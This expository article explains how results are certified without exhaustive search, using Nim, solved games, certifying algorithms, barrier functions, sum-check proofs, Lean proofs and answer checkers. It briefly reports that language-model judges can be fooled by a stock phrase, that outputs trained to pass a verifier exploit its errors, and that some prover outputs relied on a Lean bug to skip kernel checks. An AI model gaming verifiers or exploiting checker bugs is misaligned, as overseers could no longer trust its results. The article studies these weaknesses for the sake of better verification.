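# Certifying AI outputs and states without exhaustive search or lookahead

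## What it means to certify a result without checking every consequence

Certifying a result means giving a verdict that other people can rely on, for example that a proof is correct, a chess position is won, or a program fails. The most direct method is exhaustive search, which means checking every possible continuation or input. This takes too long except in small cases, so mathematicians, programmers, chess players and companies that train AI models use shortcuts, such as a rule with a proof behind it, a set of tests, or a trained model that returns a score. Some shortcuts settle the question, as a short rule does in the game of Nim, while others only give a good guess.

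### One rule in place of a game tree

Two players face several piles of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5. One could list every possible sequence of moves, but Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, gave a rule that makes the list unnecessary. It involves writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and putting a 0 beneath each column with an even number of ones and a 1 beneath each column with an odd number. Programmers know this operation as exclusive-or.

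```
3  =  0 1 1
4  =  1 0 0
5  =  1 0 1
      -----
      0 1 0  =  2
```

The result is 2, which is not zero, so the player to move can win by reducing the pile of 3 to 1. That leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, for which the result is zero. No other move makes the result zero, because the 4 would have to grow to 6 or the 5 to 7, and a move can only make a pile smaller.

The rule works because of two facts that Bouton proved. First, every move from zero leads to a non-zero result, because a move changes exactly one pile, and with the other piles unchanged, only that pile's original size gives zero. Second, from any non-zero result, some move leads to zero. To make it, the player finds the leftmost column with an odd number of ones, picks a pile with a one in that column, changes that one to a zero, and sets the digits to its right so that every column has an even number of ones. The move is legal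 because the removed one is worth more than all the digits to its right combined, so the pile gets smaller.

Every turn removes at least one counter, so the game must end, and the empty table has result zero. A player who leaves zero once can leave zero every time, while the opponent never can, so that player takes the last counter. A property that survives every allowed step in this way is called an invariant. The argument doesn't depend on any particular line of play, so the work of applying it hardly grows with the game. Three piles of a million counters allow about 10^18 positions, but applying the rule takes only three binary numbers of twenty digits each.

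### States, verdicts and the size of the tree

A state is everything about a situation that affects what can follow. In Nim, that means the pile sizes and whose turn it is. For chess, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, included the positions of the pieces, the side to move, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move (for *en passant* captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. An output is something a person or machine has produced and submitted for judgement, such as a proof, a program or a plan.

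A chess position is won for White if White can force a win however Black defends, lost for White if Black can do the same, and drawn if each side can force at least a draw. Every position has exactly one of these verdicts, since chess has no chance and no hidden information. Shannon described this as having the nature of an existence theorem, meaning that the true verdict exists but nobody has a practical method of finding it for a general position. The usual verdicts on an AI output are "correct", if it meets the stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, and "failing", if it breaks the requirement in at least one.

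Shannon also worked out how long exhaustive search would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. At one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary with one entry per position would be smaller but still too large to build. Tromp estimates in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* that there are about 4.8 * 10^44 positions, and each would need an entry.

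A program can also have too many possible inputs to test. A routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers accepts 2^128 pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10^22 years. A plan with ten options at each of fifty steps has 10^50 possible courses, and often nobody can try even one of them in advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, although finding out whether it benefits a general population takes years.

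Lookahead, or exploring some future steps before judging the present state, is of limited help because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. With *b* moves per position, a search *d* moves deep meets about *b^d* positions. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, skips lines that provably cannot change the answer. In the best case, it examines about *b^(d/2)* positions (Schaeffer et al., *Checkers Is Solved*, 2007), which would still leave 10^60 for Shannon's chess figure.

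Lookahead has to stop somewhere, and the state where it stops must then be judged by an evaluator, a trained model that scores a state by its expected result. A verifier is any procedure, programmed or trained, that accepts or rejects an output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 or 0. A verifier can be wrong, returning 1 for an incorrect solution or 0 for a correct one. A language model used as a verifier is commonly called a judge.

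A certificate is a small object that anyone can check quickly and that, if valid, guarantees that a claim is true. A completed Sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. Finding the grid may take an hour, but checking it takes a minute. Wei warns that some answers take about as much work to check as to find, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers.

### One example, or every line

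Whether a claim has a certificate that is easy to check depends a good deal on the claim's form. A single legal game that reaches a given chess position proves that the position can arise. The claim that no legal game reaches it covers all games, so a long search that fails to find one does not prove it. For his estimate, Tromp sampled two million positions at random and, with helpers, produced either a proof game or a proof of impossibility for each. According to a post in the same discussion thread, judging a position illegal can take many pages of case analysis.

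A single wrong answer shows that a program fails, but calling the program correct is a claim about all inputs. This is the point of Dijkstra's (1970) remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that Dijkstra allowed exceptions. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct.

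Games with an opponent mix the two forms. A sequence of moves that ends in checkmate shows only that White can win if Black cooperates. Proving that White can force a win requires one good move at each of White's turns and an answer to every legal reply Black could make.

To value one opening move for Black in the checkers proof, Schaeffer and colleagues had to consider all seven of White's replies. One reply leads to a draw. For the other six, they only had to show that Black gets at least a draw, because White then has no reason to prefer them. They didn't have to find out whether Black wins against any of the six. Such savings, repeated through the tree, explain how a game with 5 × 10^20 positions could be solved with a stored proof of about 10^7 positions, each representing a further search of about 10^7 positions.

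A claim about all lines of play can sometimes be proved without a search. Shannon shows that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could at least draw from the starting position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. This argument covers every possible game, but it doesn't show how White should play, and it doesn't apply to real chess, where passing is illegal.

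### Guarantees and estimates

Unlike the Nim rule, the checkers proof and the passing argument, most shortcuts in daily use do not guarantee their verdicts. For chess, Shannon proposed a formula that adds up material (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, a pawn 1), subtracts for weak pawns and adds a little for mobility. He acknowledged that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that particular positions contradict probably every one of them. For instance, when White has just captured in an exchange of queens, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move.

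An estimate can help produce a guarantee, as long as nobody confuses the two. The checkers program labelled each result as proven, partially proven (for example, "at least a draw") or heuristic, and used the heuristic scores to decide where to search next. It first treated any score above a threshold as a win and built a proof on that assumption. It then kept raising the threshold and repairing the proof until the threshold reached the value of a real win, at which point the proof no longer depended on any estimate.

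Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw. The proof required searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, in a game with roughly 10^28. Much of that effort went into positions where the program's evaluation function already showed one side clearly ahead. Skipping them would have saved a great deal of computing, but Takizawa argues that a result that leaves out the apparently obvious positions is not a solution. He suspects that the function makes large and systematic errors in positions unlikely to occur in real games. His standard seems right, because a claim about all lines of play includes the unusual positions where an estimate is least reliable.

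Guarantees also have limits. Checkers and Othello are "weakly solved", which means we know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. A strong solution would give the result for every position that can arise. Takizawa's program will never lose from the start, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. He also concedes that processor or memory faults could in principle have corrupted the computation, though he thinks they are very unlikely to change the result.

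### Counting the two kinds of error

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Neither property is enough on its own, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Few practical verifiers have both properties, so people measure how far each one falls short. Suppose a verifier checks 200 outputs, of which 120 are correct.

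| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The false reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 12 out of 120, or 10%. How far to trust an accepted output depends on both rates and on how many outputs were correct to begin with.

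Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a specialised scoring model, tested on different data, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 language models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Those programs accepted 3.7% to 20.8% of invalid solutions and rejected 29.8% to 78.9% of valid ones.

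Some theoretical work limits the probability of accepting a false claim rather than ruling it out entirely. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes interactive proofs in which a verifier questions a prover over *T* rounds and accepts a false claim with probability at most *q^T*, where *q* is below 1. If *q* is one half, ten rounds bring that probability below one in a thousand.

The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary between papers. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls its tests sound because they never reject a correct model, which is completeness in the sense above. The tests have provable detection limits, so passing them does not show that a model is right. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses "completeness" for the guarantee that no answer is missing. For example, substituting *x* = 2 into *x*² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not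 show that −2 is another.

### The order of the work

Certifying a result starts with stating the claim, and small differences in wording can change the verdict. Bouton also analysed the version of Nim in which whoever takes the last counter loses. In that version, leaving 1, 1, 0 is a mistake, while leaving 1, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0 wins, so a player who still follows the rule for the first game loses a winning position at the very end. Formal proofs carry a similar risk. The core of Lean 4, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can confirm each step of a proof, but *Grading the Graders* points out that if a language model wrote the statement, this check does not show that it is the intended one.

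Work done in advance can make the evidence for a result much easier to use. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases with ample coverage for a programming problem.

It is better for a verifier to use code than a language model for checks that a few lines of code can do exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, tended to estimate the length of a text instead of counting the words. A model that judges answers also needs knowledge of the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, *Trust but Verify* found that the answers its verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

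The acceptance rule sets how much evidence is enough and what happens to inconclusive cases. One option, suggested by the tests for optimization models, is to use exact tests for provable errors and a judge for the rest.

A checker should be tested on outputs independently known to be correct or incorrect, measuring both how often it accepts incorrect ones and how often it rejects correct ones, because it can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On one group of tasks in *VerifierBench*, the checking programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted 0.0% of the solutions designed to fool them and only 23.0% of the valid ones.

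Even good measurements of a verifier's errors can go out of date, because they cover only the outputs used in the test. Once people select outputs that pass, or train a model to pass, the outputs change, and a rare verifier mistake can become common. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false accept rate of one older judge, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%.

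## Using a certificate that can be checked cheaply

A certificate is the strongest basis for a verdict because its guarantee doesn't depend on which outputs were tested. A sound check rejects every wrong answer, even from a broken program or a model trained to get past the check. However, many claims have no known certificate short enough to check, and a certificate only covers the claim as written.

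### Programs that return a witness with the answer

An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y*, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness *w*, and a separate checker program accepts the answer only if *w* proves that *y* is right for *x*. The idea is ancient, but McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues developed a theory of it in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) and counted more than 100 examples.

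Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Division confirms that 21 divides both (1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22), but there might be a larger common divisor. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm rules this out by also returning the numbers −3 and 7, for which

−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. A faulty program that answered 7 could not supply such a pair, because every sum of this kind is a multiple of 21.

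The user only has to understand why a valid witness proves the answer, not why a witness always exists, which can be much harder. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of pairing up as many points of a network as possible, where a line must join each pair and no point can be in two pairs. The algorithm is complicated, but its witness is a number on each point, chosen so that every line either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points that share a label of 2 or more. Each point labelled 1 can be in at most one pair, and *k* points that share a higher label can form at most *k*/2 pairs among themselves, rounded down. In one example, four points have the label 1 and three have the label 2, so no pairing can have more than 4 + 1 = 5 pairs. The program's pairing has 5, so it is the largest possible.

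Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted this approach because of a bug. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tests whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. The published algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake. They changed the program so that a "yes" comes with a layout and a "no" comes with a copy of one of two small networks that nobody can draw without crossings. At first, the new program's running time grew with the square of the network's size instead of in proportion to it, and it took them some time to develop a version as fast as the original.

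A rejected witness doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the error may be only in the witness. The user discards the answer either way.

The argument behind a checker can also be faulty. To check a table of shortest distances from a starting point, it is enough to test that the start has distance 0, that no road gives a shorter route than the table claims, and that each other place has a road that exactly accounts for its distance. These tests prove the table correct only if every road has a positive length. If two places have roads of length 0 to each other, each can account for the other's distance. McConnell and colleagues give a case where two such places are at distance 1 from the start, yet a table that lists both at distance 0 passes all three tests. Checkers are usually short enough for a formal proof to rule out errors in the code. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker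 Verification*, reports that she and her colleagues verified checkers from LEDA using Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs.

Some witnesses certify only half of a claim. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The answer is 2112. A tiling with 2112 tiles proves that 2112 is enough, and a short program can check it. But proving that 2111 tiles are too few requires an argument about all tilings.

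*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model for both a proof and an explicit object, such as a tiling or a colouring, in half of its 100 olympiad problems. It scores the two separately, using a Python program to check the object. When a highly rated proof came with an object that failed the check, the proof often asserted that a suitable object existed without fully specifying it. Before a checking program entered the benchmark, it had to accept a known correct object. That test finds checkers that are too strict, but a checker that accepted everything would also pass, so finding lenient checkers depends largely on the human inspection that followed.

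McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can produce a form of witness without becoming much slower, as long as someone has a formal proof that the program's algorithm is correct. They admit that the construction is artificial, and most complex software has no such proof. In practice, someone has to find a natural witness for each problem. This tends to be harder when the answer is "no", such as when a Sudoku or a planning task has no solution.

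### Invariants and barrier functions

Some claims are about systems that run indefinitely. For example, a thermostat should keep a room within a temperature range for as long as it operates, in any weather. No finite set of simulations can cover all possible futures, but an invariant can, as the zero result did in Nim.

Let *x* be the distance of some device from its target, and suppose that each second it changes to

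*x'* = 0.5*x* + 0.1*u*,

where *u* is an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. The claim is that once |*x*| is at most 0.2, it stays there. For any such *x* and any allowed *u*,

|*x'*| ≤ 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

This one line covers every sequence of disturbances of any length. Even if *u* could take only the values −1 and 1, simulating every 50-step sequence would take about 10^15 runs.

The tighter bound |*x*| ≤ 0.1 doesn't work, because *x* = 0.1 and *u* = 1 lead to *x'* = 0.15. In general, a bound *c* works if 0.5*c* + 0.1 is no larger than *c*, so *c* must be at least 0.2. A device that starts at 0 and always meets the disturbance *u* = 1 moves to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2 and eventually passing any smaller bound. The device can still be safe when a candidate bound fails. If it only breaks at a distance of 0.3, for example, the bound of 0.2 still shows that it is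 safe.

Engineers often write such an argument as a barrier function, a function *B* that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every dangerous state, and unable to change from zero or negative to positive in one allowed step. These conditions ensure that the system never reaches a dangerous state. In the example, if the device starts within 0.2 of the target and breaks at 0.3, *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 0.2 meets all three conditions.

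A barrier function shows that a system avoids something, but not that it makes progress, since a robot can avoid things by never moving. To show progress, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. Here |*x*| can serve as one outside the safe range, because 0.5|*x*| + 0.1 is less than |*x*| whenever |*x*| is above 0.2. A device that starts far outside the range therefore moves towards it.

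### Learning a certificate and checking it with a solver

With one variable, a person can find the bound by hand. For a machine with many moving parts, a suitable function may be very hard to guess, so researchers have trained neural networks to generate candidates. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions 2019 work on learning Lyapunov functions for safe control in its review of machine learning for formal verification.

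In the usual method, a network learns a function that meets the conditions on a sample of states. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about whole regions of numbers, then searches for a state and a disturbance that violate the conditions. If it finds such a pair, the pair is added to the training data and the network is retrained. If it proves that no such pair exists, the function is a certificate, and nobody needs to trust the network or know how it arrived at the function.

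Random tests can't replace the solver. Suppose the candidate bound in the example were 0.19, which is slightly too small. It would fail only when *x* and *u* are both close to the same end of their ranges, which happens for about one pair in 1,500. A hundred random tests would miss the error about 94% of the time.

The process may also never finish. If the network proposes a bound of 0.1, the solver returns the step from 0.1 to 0.15. If the network then widens the bound just enough to include each new case, the solver finds a step from 0.15 to 0.175, then one to 0.1875, and the bound never reaches 0.2. To finish, the network has to widen the bound by more than the latest case requires. A bound of 0.25, for example, passes because 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 is 0.225. If time runs out before the solver finds a proof, the result is inconclusive.

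Size is a more serious limit. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Thirty such units can have up to 2^30 combinations of settings, about a billion, and the number doubles with each additional unit. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially. Adding variables to the system has a similar effect. Dividing each of six variables into 100 intervals gives 10^12 regions to examine.

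Even a complete proof applies only to the equation, and may not hold for the real device. If the device keeps 0.6 of its distance each second instead of 0.5, it can move from 0.2 to 0.22 and leave the certified range. One remedy is to build in a margin. The bound 0.25 is valid for any factor from 0 to 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25, and it still excludes the danger at 0.3. But then someone has to show by measurement that the factor never exceeds 0.6 and that the disturbance never exceeds 1. If nobody can write down how the environment responds, as with other people's reactions to a plan, the solver has nothing to check.

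### Checking a long computation by asking random questions

Sometimes the only obvious way to check the result of a long computation is to repeat it. According to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), researchers don't believe that every computation has a written proof much shorter than the computation itself. Interactive proofs avoid this limit by having a verifier ask a more powerful prover random questions and by allowing a small probability of error.

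The sum-check protocol is the basis of many such proofs. Its purpose is to confirm the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of 0 and 1. Take

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*.

The four values are *g*(0,0) = 1, *g*(1,0) = 3, *g*(0,1) = 4 and *g*(1,1) = 7, so the sum is 15. The prover has to convince the verifier that the sum is 15 without the verifier adding up the four values. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

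1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result, *g*₁(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 5*x* + 5.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 5 + 10 = 15, which agrees with the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and computes *g*₁(7) = 40.
3. The prover now has to show that the sum of *g*(7, *y*) over *y* is 40. It sends *g*₂(*y*) = *g*(7, *y*) = 10*y* + 15.
4. The verifier checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = 15 + 25 = 40 and picks a second random number, say 4. It computes *g*₂(4) = 55, evaluates the original polynomial once to get *g*(7, 4) = 55, and accepts.

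Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 16. The honest polynomial 5*x* + 5 would fail the first check, so the prover sends something else, such as 6*x* + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at *x* = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must therefore defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 7, the claim is that the second sum is 47, when it is really 40. The prover can send 17*y* + 15 to pass the next check, but with the random number 4 this gives 83, while *g*(7, 4) is 55, so the verifier rejects.

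In each round, the false polynomial agrees with the true one in at most *d* places, where *d* is the highest power of any single variable. With *m* variables and a number system of size |F|, the probability of accepting a false sum is therefore at most *m* × *d* / |F|. Here that bound is 2/101, or about 2%. Replacing 101 with a 128-bit prime would make it negligible.

The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the first one would be 7, it could claim a sum of 16 and send 36*x* + 91. Modulo 101, that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, and its value at 7 is 40, the same as the honest polynomial's. From then on, the prover could answer honestly and the verifier would accept the false sum.

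With two variables, the protocol takes more work than adding four numbers. With 40 variables, the sum has about 10^12 terms, but the verifier needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. The prover still has to do the full computation, and in early protocols it had to do far more work than the original computation required. MIT's notes describe a later protocol, built from sum-check, that keeps the prover's work manageable. The verifier's work in that protocol grows mainly with the length of the input and the longest chain of dependent steps, so checking is much less work than recomputing when many steps can run in parallel, but only slightly less when each step needs the result of the one before.

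*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes proofs of this kind for AI safety, as an alternative to having two models argue before a judge. It also considers a weaker version whose guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing time. Standard sum-check assumes exact arithmetic, but most numerical software, including neural networks, rounds its results. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapted the protocol so that the verifier tolerates small differences in each round. The verifier is then less likely to catch a small error in the claimed sum than a large one.

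Such a proof can show that a computation followed its instructions. If a language model answered a medical question, the proof would show that the stated model produced the answer, but not whether the treatment works.

### Models trained to prove their own answers

A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that its answer to a particular question is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a model to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound against any prover, however powerful, including one with access to the verifier's code.

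A model is *β*-Self-Proving if, for inputs drawn from a given source, it produces an answer and gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least *β*. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, then the model is correct with probability at least *β* − *s*. The verifier must meet this error bound on every input, even though the model only has to succeed on typical ones.

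The experiment used the greatest common divisor again, and the model had to write proofs like the −3 and 7 in the earlier example. The researchers trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
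| Examples of proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its false accept rate is zero for all of these models. It does reject correct answers that a model fails to prove. It rejected about 39% of correct answers when the models were trained on plain examples of proofs, and under 3% when the examples included intermediate steps. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

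Training with rewards from the verifier was much slower. The model learns from its own attempts that the verifier accepts, so it must already succeed some of the time. Amit and colleagues needed four million rounds of this training to raise the share of proved answers from 40% to nearly 80%, while training on examples with intermediate steps reached 96% in 100,000 rounds.

Euclid's algorithm already finds the greatest common divisor perfectly and supplies the witness, so nobody needs a neural network for this task. The result shows that a model can learn to write proofs along with its answers when the right proof system is already known. In theory, the approach extends to a very large class of problems, including any yes-or-no question a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But each task needs a hand-written verifier, and writing one requires an exact definition of a correct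 answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that earlier work of this type depends on such verifiers. A trained verifier would be easier to obtain for a new task, but it would lack the proof that makes the method attractive.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean can verify proofs in many areas of mathematics. It uses a formal language for both the theorem and its proof. If the kernel, Lean's core program, accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

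The formal theorem can still differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is then false for natural numbers, since *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give 3 instead of 2. Division by zero also gives 0. Someone who translates a textbook exercise without allowing for these conventions may produce a statement that is impossible to prove or far easier than the exercise.

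Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. This number is not an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and a warning may only mean that the checking program failed to prove that a step was safe. For 398 of the warnings, however, the program proved the defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

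One problem had assumptions that contradicted each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem in a few words without doing the intended mathematics. Another problem had an error in its original text. It asked about whole numbers satisfying *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* and gave the solutions as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The formula should have *x* and *u* swapped. For example, the solution *x* = 0, *y* = 1 gives *u* = 1, so the left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version also left out the definition of *u*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting defects can raise or lower a prover's score, since some faulty problems are too easy and others are impossible.

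The guarantee also holds only if the kernel checked the proof. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug allowed one command to report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal checks. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Another command makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. The Lean community now offers a stricter checking tool, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids this second command. It would not have caught every problem of this kind, including the earlier bug.

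When a language model also does the translation, errors can be frequent. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses such a system to produce training rewards. One model writes up to eight formal versions of a mathematical claim, a second picks a version it judges faithful, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. The kernel checks the proof, but only a language model checks whether the formal version means the same thing as the original claim. *Checking the Checkers* cites a precision of 84.5% for a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. If the kernel checked the proofs correctly, most of those errors presumably came from the translation.

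*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a procedure in which one copy of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another copy criticises it until it finds no more faults. The model then translates the result into Lean. A person checks that the assumptions and conclusion mean the same as those of the original theorem, and Lean checks the proof. If the person and Lean make no mistakes, the formal proof is valid. The proof in ordinary language may still be wrong, because nobody has compared the two proofs step by step.

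The human part was slower than they expected. They reported solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures, but warned readers not to treat any proof as correct until the checking was complete.

OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, faces the same bottleneck on a larger scale. It contains 722 manuscripts, only some of which have Lean proofs. For those, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal theorem and its definitions match the result the manuscript announces. This can be quick for a statement about whole numbers but slow for a theorem that rests on many specialised definitions. The other manuscripts have no certificate, so someone has to check the written argument itself.

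## Comparing answers and running tests

When an answer has no certificate, a short program can often compare it with a stored answer or run it on some sample inputs. These checks are fast and repeatable, and AI companies use them to score models and reward them in training. But the checks test only some of what a correct answer implies, so they accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

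### Comparing an answer with a reference

Suppose the answer key for a geometry problem lists π/4, and a model ends its solution with "so the angle is 45°". An answer checker first extracts the final answer and normalises it, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands. It then tests whether the result is equivalent to the key, which it can do by comparing characters, comparing decimal values within a tolerance, or using an algebra program to check whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero.

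Each step can fail. Many developers use the open-source checker Math-Verify, but *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can return wrong verdicts for unusual formatting and for problems with several answers, and that parsing the answer key can change the expression in it.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers on a reasoning model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. Precision was at least 0.99, so an accepted answer was almost always correct. Recall, the share of correct answers accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 depending on the checker. The rejected correct answers included 45°, where the key had π/4, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, where the key had the same quantity written as a binomial coefficient. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was only 0.35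 to 0.58.

These errors lower a model's score. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score about 69% with a recall of 0.86 and 74% with a recall of 0.93. Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as the answering model gets stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. A fixed checker can therefore understate a new model's improvement.

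*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines which answers checkers misjudge. It rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that accepts the original but rejects the rewritten version has made an error, so nobody has to judge the case by hand.

| Checker | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 12.7% |
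| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. Under the default setting, 93.0% of the errors came from spaces and punctuation, which are much easier to fix than advanced mathematical notation. The checker in the second row never rejected a correct answer that it could process, but it failed to process about one in eight. A user who counts those failures as wrong answers would be attributing the checker's failures to the model.

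That second checker also accepted wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. When Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for reference values below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. Its average false accept rate of 16.0% on these answers is a poor guide to any particular use, because the rate depends on the size of the answers. On a set of counting problems with answers of 10,000 or more, it would accept every off-by-one mistake.

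The acceptance figures are better for comparing checkers than for predicting scores, since real models don't produce these variants at the same rates. Each checker was also tested only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, and Xin invented 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers. Without those 2,000, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers change places.

The answer key can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that collected answers from a model that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels. 16.4% of them were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

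One remedy is to have a language model recheck only the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98 on the hardest of their four problem sets, while precision stayed at about 0.98. Rechecking matters most when answers are hard to compare, according to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which describes training models with both types of checker.

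Some questions have too many correct answers to list in an answer key. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model has to find counterexamples in algebra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. The programs rely on heuristics and finite simplifications that could fail in theory, so one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the model's answers. Of the 101 answers the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid. The paper reports a false accept rate of 2.0%, but this figure is the share of accepted answers that were invalid, so it corresponds to a precision of 98%. The actual false accept rate is the share of invalid answers that the programs accept, which also depends on how many answers they accept and reject in normal use.

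### What a clean run of tests supports

A unit test runs part of a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. If a program passes every test, how often might it still fail?

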